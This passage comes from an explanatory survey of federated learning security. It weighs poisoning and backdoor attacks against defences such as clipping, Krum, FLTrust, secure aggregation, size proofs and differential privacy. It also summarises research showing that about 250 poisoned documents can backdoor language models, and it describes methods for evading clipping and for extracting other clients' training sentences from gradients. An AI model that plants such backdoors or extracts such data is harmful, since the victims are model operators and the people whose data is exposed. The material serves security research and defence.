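Cao and Gong dispute the conclusion. They argue that Shejwalkar's group estimated the cost of the wrong attack, since fake clients cost much less than compromised phones. Random selection also doesn't help against a large number of fakes, because each round contains roughly the same share of them as the whole population. Cao and Gong's MPAF attack worked about equally well against a trimmed mean when the server picked anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of clients.

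In a system with 1,000,000 genuine clients, an attacker would need about 111,000 fake clients to make up 10 per cent of all participants. If one PC could run 50 emulated phones, keeping all the fakes available would take more than 2,200 PCs, which a well-funded attacker could rent. With clipping and 1,000 clients per round, the fakes' combined push over 3,000 rounds could reach $300C$, a thousand times that of the 100 compromised phones.

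Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case by assuming that operators keep fake clients out. They argue that a company facing attackers with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. That figure suggests that accounts are very cheap to create, although a website account is easier to fake than a phone that passes a hardware check. The two groups mostly disagree about how well such checks work, and neither tested them. An operator with weak checks can't rely on the figures of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

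Cao and Gong's second objection is that a single compromised client can do serious harm if the server picks it near the end of training, too late for honest clients to repair the model. They argue that security depends on the worst case, even if it is improbable. They did not test this claim, and Shejwalkar's measure of accuracy could not have detected such harm. In the example with 1,000,000 clients, the chance that an attacker takes part is 9.5 per cent for the final round and about 63 per cent for at least one of the last ten rounds.

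The objection holds for plain averaging, where one late update can destroy the model. But an operator would notice the collapse in testing and could return to an earlier version, so the attack would only cause a delay. The objection is much weaker when the server clips updates, because a single late attacker among 1,000 clients can barely change the model.

A small loss of accuracy may be more dangerous than a collapse. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85. A competitor might find such an attack worthwhile. But the attacker would usually need to control far more than 0.01 per cent of the clients to cause a loss of that size despite clipping.

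### Flaws in the tests

Two reviews published in 2025 suggest that both attacks and defences can look better in research papers than they would in use. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined how 50 papers tested their defences. About 30 per cent relied on MNIST digits, and around half gave all clients similar data, which makes attackers easier to spot. About 40 per cent used only simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels. Only 24 per cent tested systems with many devices, and 4 per cent looked at how well the model worked for individual clients.

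About 40 per cent of the studies also used a slow training method, which tends to exaggerate the damage from attacks. In one earlier study, an attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96 to 81 per cent over 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues used a faster method that needed only 50 rounds, which gave the attacker less time to act, and the same attack lowered accuracy from 98 to 96 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a trimmed mean still fell by up to 50 per cent when a fifth of the clients were malicious.

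Khan and colleagues also tested a much larger system, in which 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow trained a language model on their own posts. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds and used no robust aggregation rule. An attack by 20 per cent of users did serious damage, but one by a small share had no effect. The paper puts the threshold at 5 per cent in one sentence and 2 per cent in another, though even 2 per cent would be nearly 7,000 users.

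This supports the dilution argument on real people's text, but it can't mean that a plain average is safe against updates of any size. With 2 per cent of users malicious, nearly two thirds of the rounds would contain at least one attacker, and an enormous update in any of those rounds should have ruined the model. Either the attackers kept their updates fairly small, or the server's training method reduced their effect. The server used Adam, which scales each step according to the size of recent updates and so acts a little like clipping.

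Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages for some of the defences. The first two columns of figures show the model's accuracy under eight attacks on the updates, most of them untargeted. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95 per cent on MNIST and 71 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often seven other attacks, mostly backdoors, caused the model to make the mistake the attacker had chosen.

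| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success of backdoors and similar attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62% | 57% | 77% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% |

FLTrust did best in all three columns, but it needs a clean set of examples on the server. When clients' data differed, it kept average accuracy at about 80 per cent under the first group of attacks, compared with about 66 per cent for the next best defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with varied data.

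They also found that two of the simplest attacks, random noise and reversed updates, were among the most damaging on average. Khan's group regard such attacks as too weak for a fair test, but the two views may not conflict, because the averages include defences that let large distortions through. An operator has to worry about the strongest attack on the one defence it uses, which an average doesn't show. FLTrust, for example, did well on average, but PoisonedFL, an attack that uses fake clients, defeated it.

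Every client took part in every round, so the benchmark leaves out the random selection that the dilution argument depends on. Its results apply more directly to a group of hospitals than to a phone network.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Dilution protects less well against backdoors, because honest clients seldom have data that would correct a mistake on a rare phrase. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control only about 0.01 per cent of Reddit users to plant a backdoor that worked half the time against a server that averaged updates without clipping them. Shejwalkar's group calls that share of users realistic.

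Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their simulations. They acknowledge that data with false labels can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though the same method has little effect as an untargeted attack.

Researchers had already disagreed about how well clipping stops backdoors. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Ziteng Sun, Peter Kairouz and colleagues (2019) proposed norm clipping as a defence that could weaken a backdoor without much effect on the model's performance on its normal task. Hongyi Wang, Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied with *Attack of the Tails*, which introduced backdoors for inputs that a model rarely receives.

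Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker on a digit-recognition system can train its model on a mix of ordinary digits and digits from historical documents, which have more varied handwriting and more background noise. The model learns to misread the old digits but still reads modern ones correctly. Few honest clients hold similar images, and a standard test set is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker keeps its model within the permitted distance of the global model during training to get past clipping.

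In the benchmark, backdoors on rare inputs succeeded 60 per cent of the time on MNIST and 41 per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over all the defences. An older method, which needs a visible pattern on each picture, succeeded 73 per cent of the time on MNIST and 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

Clipping on its own barely helped against backdoors and similar attacks, which succeeded 76 per cent of the time with it and 77 per cent without it. This favours Wang's side of the argument for small systems, although the result depends on how tight the clipping limit is. It doesn't show what 100 compromised phones could do among a million. Together they could move the model by at most $0.3C$. Little of that small change would be lost if honest training didn't alter the affected parameters, but whether it would be enough for the attack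 to succeed depends on the model and the phrase.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The dilution argument assumes that poison weakens as the amount of honest data grows. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The share of poisoned documents needed therefore shrank as the dataset grew.

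The study concerns central training, in which the model processes every document. In federated learning, the server may never select most of the phones. Suppose training takes 3,000 rounds with 1,000 phones each, in a network of 100 million phones. The server fills three million places, so a given phone has about a 3 per cent chance of taking part. If each poisoned phone held one poisoned document, an attacker would need more than 8,000 such phones for the model to train on 250 of the documents. If the network were ten times as large and training lasted the same number of rounds, the attacker would need ten times as many phones. Random selection would therefore restore some of the protection that a larger dataset did not provide in the central experiment.

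An attacker could instead put all 250 documents on one phone, but that phone would probably never take part. If it did, all its documents would go into a single update that carried a thousandth of the weight in one round. Spreading them over many phones would avoid this, and each phone would then hold one odd document among its owner's real messages. The number needed might no longer be 250, because each phone trains for several steps before the server averages the results, and clipping may shrink what it sends. Still, the central result gives operators a reason not to judge the risk of a backdoor only by the percentage an attacker controls.

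## Hiding updates from the server while still checking them

Medians, Krum and filters such as FLTrust require the server to read each client's update. That weakens privacy, because an update can reveal the data the client trained on. Operators can use cryptography to hide updates from the server, but then the server can't check them with these methods in the usual way.

### How updates give away the data

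In the simplest case, anyone who has an update can recover the data with one division. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input values $x_j$ by parameters $W_{ij}$ and adds a constant $b_i$. If a client trains on a single example, the gradients that make up its update are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=\delta_i$$

where $L$ is the model's error and $\delta_i$ measures how strongly the error depends on the layer's $i$-th output. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x_j$, the client's exact input. When a client trains on many examples, their gradients add up and the division gives only a mixture of the inputs.

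Researchers have become better at separating such mixtures. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that an attacker can start with random data and adjust it until its gradients match those in the update. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how later attacks moved from single examples to large batches, and from pictures to text.

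In most attacks on text, the attacker was a server that could see one client's update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, tested a fellow client that sees only the global model before and after a round. This client works out the average update from the difference between the two models and subtracts its own contribution, much as some poisoning attackers do to estimate honest updates. It then has the average of everyone else's updates and searches it for sentences in four steps:

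1. It lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the other clients trained on. Many models keep a row of parameters for each input token, and training changes the row only if the token occurs in the data. In one test, the attacker found 866 of 921 tokens this way, with no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens. It prefers sentences that the model finds fluent and that fit the gradients at the model's output, which carry traces of the text that came before each token.
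3. It calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in the average at a consistent strength.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and starts again.

In a test with four other clients, each training on 32 short film-review sentences, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78 per cent. In a smaller test, the attack recovered all 32 sentences from emails at length limits of 16 to 48 tokens. The paper also reports recovering up to 80.2 per cent of sentences from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). Older methods recovered no sentences exactly in that range.

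The full version of the attack works only on one family of language models, which includes the openly available Pythia and GPT-J. According to the paper's summary, every recovered sentence was correct, but in a test on emails, only 80 per cent were correct when the text was 64 tokens long, and 67 per cent at 96 tokens.

Recovery also falls as the average covers more text. It was between 41 and 43 per cent with 512 sentences and approached zero in the largest mixtures. A round in which 1,000 phones each train on 200 sentences would combine 200,000 sentences. However, a better attack may recover more. *TIGER* (2026), which presents another attack on text, warns that the failure of existing methods may understate the real risk.

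Clipping did not affect the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, but adding random noise to the gradients stopped it at every noise level they tried. Their result shows that hiding individual updates is not enough when few clients take part. But a server that receives every update separately has a much easier task than their attacker, and hiding the updates removes that advantage.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

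In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the first secure aggregation protocol designed for federated learning. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The table shows this for a single parameter.

| Client | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
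|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 | −17 | | 26 |
| B | 5 | −40 | | +62 | 27 |
| C | −2 | | +17 | −62 | −47 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum of 6. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, and the masks are spread evenly over the whole range. Each masked value is then equally likely to be any number in that range, so it reveals nothing by itself.

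If C's phone loses its connection, its masks don't cancel, and the server gets 53 from A and B instead of 8. Clients therefore give each other pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks in advance, so the remaining clients can help the server remove the masks that didn't cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client would send 1.73 times as much data as without the protocol.

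The same masks also hide attacks. If B sends a false update of 5,000 instead of 5, the server receives 5,022 from B, which looks as random as the other masked values. The sum is then 5,001. Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't take their median, run Krum, compare B's update with a clean reference or check whether several clients are suspiciously alike. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but an attacker who has replaced the training program will ignore the request.

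The server can still discard a round if the sum is absurd, but it can't tell which client was responsible. An attacker with one client in every round could therefore stop training altogether. A backdoor that changes the sum only slightly would give the server no reason to discard the round.

### Comparing updates through secret shares

One solution is for clients to compare the updates together without seeing one another's. BREA, which Jinhyun So, Başak Güler and Salman Avestimehr proposed in 2020, does this with secret sharing. To share the number 7, for example, a client could pick a random slope of 3 and calculate $7+3t$. It would then give 10 to the first client ($t=1$), 13 to the second and 16 to the third. A single share reveals nothing about the 7, but any two determine the line and therefore the 7. Clients can also add and multiply shares to get shares of the result.

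In BREA, every client splits its update in this way and sends a share to every other client. For each pair of updates, the clients use their shares to calculate partial results, which the server combines to get the squared distance between the two. The server then uses a version of Krum to choose which updates to accept, and asks the clients for the sum of those updates only.

The server never sees an update, but it learns how far apart all of them are. This alone can show which clients have similar data, and it reveals more if the server has accomplices among the clients. Suppose the accomplices send updates $v$ and $w$, and an honest client sends a hidden update $u$. The distances give the server

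$$\|u-v\|^2-\|u-w\|^2=\|v\|^2-\|w\|^2+2\,u\cdot(w-v)$$

The server knows everything in this equation except $u\cdot(w-v)$, so it can calculate that term. If $v$ and $w$ differ only in a parameter that belongs to one rare word, the result is the honest client's change to that parameter, which may show whether its user typed the word. With two accomplices, the server can learn a narrow fact like this about everyone in the round, though it can't reconstruct a million parameters.

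BREA also keeps updates private only if the number of clients pooling their shares stays below a limit, because enough shares together reveal the updates. The communication and computation it needs rise steeply with the number of clients. Each share is as long as the update, so with 1,000 clients and a million four-byte parameters, every client would upload about 4 gigabytes instead of 4 megabytes. The clients would also have to compare 499,500 pairs of updates. BREA might be practical for ten hospitals, but not for phones.

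Rules such as Krum and the median generally take a lot of computation on hidden data. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program working on hidden values must take the same steps whatever those values are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. This makes even comparing two numbers slow, and sorting requires many comparisons.

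### Adding up small groups

The server can also divide the clients at random into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. This needs no new cryptography. It also reduces the work of secure aggregation, because clients exchange masks only within their own group.

A group average is contaminated if the group contains even one attacker, and the median can fail once half the averages are contaminated. If a share $p$ of clients are attackers and each group has $g$ members, the expected share of contaminated groups is $1-(1-p)^g$. The table shows when this share reaches one half.

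| Clients per group | Honest clients needed to hide one update | Share of attackers at which half the groups are contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 19 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 99 | 0.7% |

Larger groups protect privacy better but tolerate fewer attackers. Groups of five offer weak privacy by current standards. A server could try the method from Shrikanth's team on each group's average, and that method recovered 78 per cent of the sentences from a mixture of four clients. Clients also have to trust the server to form the groups at random, because a dishonest server could put one person in a group with four clients it controls.

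Larger groups give honest minorities more influence. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of phones belonged to people who write in Catalan, and their updates had no effect on the median of individual updates. With random groups of ten, about 60 per cent contain no Catalan speaker, so the median still doesn't move. With groups of 20, only 36 per cent contain none, and the median group has one. The parameter then moves by 0.05, the same as under a plain average. A few attackers would gain influence in the same way.

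### Proving that an update is small

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that its update stays within a size limit without revealing anything else about it. The client first sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. It then proves that the committed update is within the limit and that its masked or encrypted message contains the same update. The server rejects clients whose proofs fail. This restores the protection of norm clipping, although clipping shrinks oversized updates instead of rejecting them.

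Three earlier systems made such checks practical on a small scale. In EIFFeL, which Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2022, clients check one another's updates through secret shares, and the work for each client grows with the square of the number of clients. RoFL, by Hidde Lycklama and colleagues, avoids this by having each client prove to the server that the numbers in its update lie within a range. But if the server catches a cheat, it has to abandon the round. ACORN, by James Bell and colleagues, has two versions. ACORN-detect has smaller proofs than RoFL but also stops when a client cheats. ACORN-robust finds and removes the cheats through further exchanges.

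Long exchanges with phones are a problem because some phones drop out at every step. If 1 per cent fail to answer in time at each of 20 steps, the system loses about a fifth of them. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs only three steps, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust.

An Armadillo client encrypts its update with a short random key and splits the key into shares for a committee of 512 other clients. It also proves that the update is within the limits and that it encrypted the update and split the key correctly. The server discards clients with invalid proofs and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. Each committee member adds up its shares of the remaining clients' keys and sends the server only the total. The server uses these totals to recover the sum of the keys and decrypt the sum of the updates, but it never learns the key to a single update.

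If a client gives a committee member a bad share, the member can file a complaint that the server can verify, and the server removes the client. Dishonest clients can therefore affect the result only by sending false updates of a permitted size. This guarantee holds as long as the proportions of dishonest and disconnected clients stay within set limits. Ma and colleagues set both limits at 5 per cent in their main settings.

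In a simulation with 1,000 clients, one round of aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. The ACORN-robust figures are partly estimates. Its designers never built it, so Ma's group worked out the cost from the individual operations.

Armadillo protects privacy from a curious server only if the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could forward false information to a committee member and provoke a complaint that reveals a share of an honest client's key. Ma and colleagues argue that RoFL and ACORN-detect are no better in this respect, because neither has a formal proof of its claimed privacy against a dishonest server.

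### What a size proof leaves open

Suppose a model has two parameters and the size limit is 1. An honest client sends the update $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which improves the model, and an attacker sends $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, which undoes the improvement. Both updates have length 1, so both clients can give a valid proof, and the proofs look the same to the server.

A proof that an update is within the size limit doesn't show that the update came from training, or that the client has any data. The fake clients in PoisonedFL defeated norm clipping, and they could have shortened their updates and then proved that they met the limit. Ma and colleagues accept that more sophisticated attacks get past size limits, and describe the limits as a pragmatic first line of defence against simple attacks. That seems right, since a limit stops a single client from replacing the whole model.

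Even a proof that the client ran the official training program correctly wouldn't guarantee that its update is harmless, because the client could have run the program on poisoned data.

### Checking direction as well as size

Some newer systems check an update's direction. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts FLTrust, which weights clients by how closely their updates agree with a reference update calculated from clean examples. In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own weight, applies it to its update and encrypts the result. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly. The proof is 803 bytes regardless of model size, and the server checks it in about 0.4 seconds.

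The system needs two servers. One adds up encrypted updates that it can't read, and the other holds the decryption key but receives only the sum. If they worked together, they could read every client's update. Fan and colleagues argue that contracts and audits can prevent this when the servers belong to separate organisations. Ma and colleagues are more sceptical of two-server arrangements because companies that use federated learning have generally relied on a single server.

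ByzSFL also gives attackers something that ordinary FLTrust does not have to reveal. Clients can't calculate their weights without the reference update, so the server sends it to all of them, including the dishonest ones. Suppose an attacker sends an update at an angle $\theta$ to the reference $g^*$. FLTrust scales the update to the length of $g^*$ and multiplies it by $\cos\theta$. Before the server divides by the total weight, the part that points away from the reference has length

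$$\|g^*\|\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\;\le\;\tfrac12\|g^*\|$$

The attacker does best by sending an update at 45 degrees to the reference update. This lets it push the model in any direction perpendicular to the reference, with half the strength of the full reference update. The weight for the attacker's update is correct, so its proof is valid. PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust even without access to the reference. The tests of ByzSFL measure time and traffic, not resistance to either kind of attack.

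SLVR, which Jihye Choi and colleagues also published in 2025, tests updates on clients' private data, so it doesn't need clean public examples. Several parties jointly run each hidden update on other clients' data and check, for instance, how accurate the resulting model is, without any of them seeing the update or the data. Accuracy is closer to what an operator wants to know than an update's size or angle, but an accuracy test can miss a backdoor, and dishonest clients can supply bad test data. Running the model on hidden data also takes far more computation than checking an update's size.

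In the system from Lesaignoux's group, by contrast, the server sees every update in full, and the proofs let outside auditors check that it applied its filter honestly. The server compares each update with the average of all of them, rejects those whose direction differs too much from that average, and averages the rest. The auditors can verify this without seeing any update or learning how many the server rejected. The system therefore protects clients against a server that tampers with the result, but not against one that reads their updates.

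Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this filter because it is easier to prove than a median. In tests with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious, it lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. An earlier filter from some of the same researchers lost 1.8 but is impractical to prove. The tests used only 20 clients on two of the three datasets and 30 or 50 on the third (the paper gives both figures), and they included no backdoor attacks. The researchers estimate that with 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the server would need about 30 minutes to produce one round's proofs and an auditor would need about 14 minutes to check them.

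### What the checks cost

The table compares systems that hide updates from the server. The figures for Armadillo's client time and for ByzSFL are measurements, while those for BREA and ACORN-robust are calculated from their designs.

| System | What it checks | Parameters | Clients | Time per client | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Distances between updates | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | – | 4 GB |
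| ACORN-robust | Size | 16,000 | 1,000 | 9 s | – |
| Armadillo | Size | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 s | 166 KB |
| Armadillo | Size | 16,000 | 1,000 | 15 s | 660 KB |
| ByzSFL | Agreement with a reference | 9,000 | 2 | 4 s | 4.4 MB |
| ByzSFL | Agreement with a reference | 304,000 | 2 | 85 s | 128 MB |

These models are tiny compared with the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, which had 10 million parameters, and current language models, which have billions. If computing time and upload size kept growing in proportion to model size, a client training that predictor would need about two and a half hours per round with Armadillo and upload about 320 megabytes, compared with 46 minutes and 4.2 gigabytes with ByzSFL. The measurements come from a recent Apple processor and a desktop PC, and many phones would be slower.

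Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and regard large language models as out of scope. For a large model, an operator could reduce the overhead by training only a small part of it, or could run the checks inside secure hardware that hides the updates from the server's owner.

The number of clients affects ByzSFL's speed less than its two-client tests might suggest. With 128 clients and 19,000 parameters, the first server needed 18 seconds to add up the encrypted updates and 47 seconds to check the proofs. In a comparison with other systems, ByzSFL took 38 seconds per round and RoFL, the nearest practical alternative, took 122 to 131, so ByzSFL was only about three times as fast. Fan and colleagues describe ByzSFL as about 100 times faster than existing systems based on a comparison with a version they built themselves, in which the server calculates the weights on encrypted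 data. That version took 3,224 seconds per round.

### Fake clients that expose a real one

Fake clients can also attack privacy. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues showed in 2023 that a dishonest server can use them to get around secure aggregation. The server fills a round with clients that it controls, plus one real user. It knows the false updates $f_1$ to $f_{n-1}$, so when it receives the sum $S$, it calculates the user's update as

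$$u=S-(f_1+\dots+f_{n-1})$$

The cryptography still works correctly and reveals only the sum of the updates, but the sum hides a person's update only if other people contribute to it. Some systems also have each client add a small amount of random noise, so that the total noise protects everyone. Fake clients can leave out their noise, so only the victim's small share remains. The server can then try to reconstruct the victim's data from the update.

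Proofs of size don't prevent this, because a fake client can send all zeros, which is within any size limit. Armadillo's committee refuses to continue if too few clients take part, but it can't tell whether those clients belong to real people. Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that only a small share of clients collude with the server.

A server may be able to isolate a client's update without using fake clients. Ma and colleagues describe an attack by Dario Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends different models to different clients. For instance, it could give everyone except the victim a model designed to stay unchanged during training. The other clients' updates would then be zero, so the sum would equal the victim's update. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a fingerprint of the model it received, so that the committee can exclude anyone whose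 model differs from the majority's. This defense works only if most clients in the round are real.

They also point to research by So and colleagues on what a server can learn by comparing rounds. If clients A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the two summed updates is roughly C's update, provided that A's and B's updates haven't changed much. The server can avoid this by always selecting the same clients together, but users have to trust it to do so.

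Boenisch and colleagues trace the problem to the server's control over who takes part. They conclude that people should join only if they trust the server or if their own devices add enough noise to protect them without help from others. Credentials from an independent issuer keep out poisoners' fake clients. They would also keep out fake clients created by the server, which would help protect honest users' privacy.

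### Poisoned data that exposes other people

Ordinary participants can attack privacy too. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone who poisons a small part of the training data can make the finished model reveal more about other people's data. In one attack, the attacker tests whether a particular picture was in the training set by adding several copies of it with a wrong label. The model then predicts the wrong label confidently if nobody else supplied the picture, but is noticeably less confident if somebody supplied it with the correct label, because the two labels conflict.

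Without poisoning, the attacker could identify 7 per cent of the pictures that were in the training set while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of those that weren't. Eight poisoned copies of each picture raised this to 59 per cent. The attack can be serious if the data are medical, since showing that a person's record was used to train a model for cancer patients reveals that the person has cancer.

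Tramèr and colleagues trained their models centrally. The attack might be weaker in a federated system, because the server averages the updates and may never select the attacker and the victim close together. But secure aggregation wouldn't stop it, because the attacker only needs to contribute bad data and examine the finished model, not see anyone's update. A size proof wouldn't stop it either if the mislabelled pictures produced an update of normal size.

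Secure aggregation keeps the server from reading individual updates but also makes it harder to catch a participant who poisons the model to learn about someone else. This weakens the privacy argument for giving up checks on clients.

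## How privacy noise limits manipulation, or makes it easier

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates and the finished model can reveal information about one person, so operators may also add differential privacy noise. This noise limits manipulation when the server adds it, but can make manipulation easier when each client adds its own.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

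$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Outcomes have probabilities because the noise is random. Leaving $\delta$ aside, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means that changing one record can make any outcome at most 11 per cent more likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the outcome can become at most 2.7 times as likely, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 8, nearly 3,000 times. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy and needs more noise. $\delta$, often 0.00001, allows a small extra probability beyond these limits.

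A record can be a single sentence or all the data one client holds. A guarantee for single sentences only weakly limits the influence of a client who supplies 200 of them, so the relevant guarantee against dishonest clients is one that treats each client as one record.

With central differential privacy, clients send their real updates. The server clips them to a fixed maximum length, averages them and adds noise to the result. With local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its own message, so that any message is almost equally likely whatever data the client holds. The server never receives anything accurate about one person, so nobody has to trust it. But each client's noise has to hide that client's data on its own. If 1,000 clients each add as much noise as the server would have added once, the sum contains about 32 times as much, because independent noise grows with the square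 root of the number of sources.

The $\varepsilon$ also has to cover all of training. In the simplest accounting, 300 rounds with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 each add up to 30, which gives almost no protection, although more careful accounting gives a lower total.

### Central noise against a few attackers

Suppose that $k$ clients are dishonest. Replacing their honest contributions with false ones, one client at a time, changes one record at each step, and each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. After $k$ steps,

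$$P_{\text{attacked}}[S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,P_{\text{honest}}[S]$$

If honest training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a keyboard model that completes a politician's name with an insult, ten attackers can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the upper limit is about 22,000 times the original chance, or 22, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

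| Dishonest clients | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 148 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 11 trillion |
| 50 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁶⁵ |

The total number of clients doesn't appear in the bound, but it matters indirectly. The same noise distorts an average less when it covers more people, so a large system can tolerate a smaller $\varepsilon$. The operator would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 to keep the factor at 2.7 against 100 compromised phones. Against the 240 fake clients in the PoisonedFL experiments, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would allow a factor of 26 billion.

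In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved a version of this bound for poisoned training examples. They score how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and show that changing $k$ examples can't reduce the expected score below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. To cut the expected score to a tenth, an attacker has to change at least 24 examples if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but only three if it is 1. A $\delta$ above zero weakens the guarantee. With ten attackers and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 adds about 0.00016 to the permitted probability of any outcome. That is harmless for most purposes, but not for an outcome that should almost never happen.

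The bound limits the probability of any outcome, including a backdoor on a phrase that nobody else types. This is an advantage over the guarantees for medians and Krum, which limit how far the parameters move. The bound also doesn't depend on the data being secret, because the attacker in the theorem knows the full training set and the training procedure, and lacks only the random noise that the learner draws.

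The same argument applies to false updates in federated learning, as long as $\varepsilon$ is defined with each client as one record and the server clips every update itself.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners that train centrally on small datasets. With 317 training examples and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, changing ten examples achieved little. With 1,598 wines and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, changing 100 examples pushed the model towards giving a poor wine a high rating. With the number of poisoned examples fixed at 100, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the attack closer to the theoretical limit. In most tests the attack fell well short of that limit, and the researchers don't claim to know whether this is because private learners resist better than the theorem guarantees or because a better attack exists.

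### Why local noise magnifies a lie

Randomised response, an old technique for asking embarrassing questions in surveys, shows what goes wrong. Each person has a true answer, yes or no. They report it truthfully with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and otherwise report the opposite. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, people tell the truth 52.5 per cent of the time, so a single answer reveals almost nothing. But the server can still estimate the true share of yes answers. If $f$ is that share and $y$ is the share of reports that say yes, then on average $y=fp+(1-f)(1-p)$, so the server calculates

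$$\hat f=\frac{y-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

Now suppose that nobody's true answer is yes, but a fraction $\alpha$ of the participants skip the randomisation and always report yes. The average share of yes reports is then $\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-p)$, and the server's estimate is

$$\hat f=\frac{\alpha p}{2p-1}=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Suppose a million people all have no as their true answer, but 10,000 of them lie by skipping the randomisation and reporting yes. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the honest people alone would produce 47.5 per cent yes reports, and the liars raise this to about 48.0 per cent. To correct for the randomisation, the server divides that half-point difference by 0.05, which gives an estimate that 10.5 per cent of people have yes as their true answer. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the same liars shift the estimate by 1.6 points. Without noise, they would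 shift it by exactly 1 point. They would also shift it by 1 point if they lied about their answer but then randomised it honestly.

Adding participants reduces the error from randomisation but not the shift caused by a fixed percentage of liars. At this $\varepsilon$, randomisation alone causes a typical error of about 10 points with 10,000 people and 1 point with a million. If 1 per cent of participants lie, they shift the result by 10.5 points in both cases.

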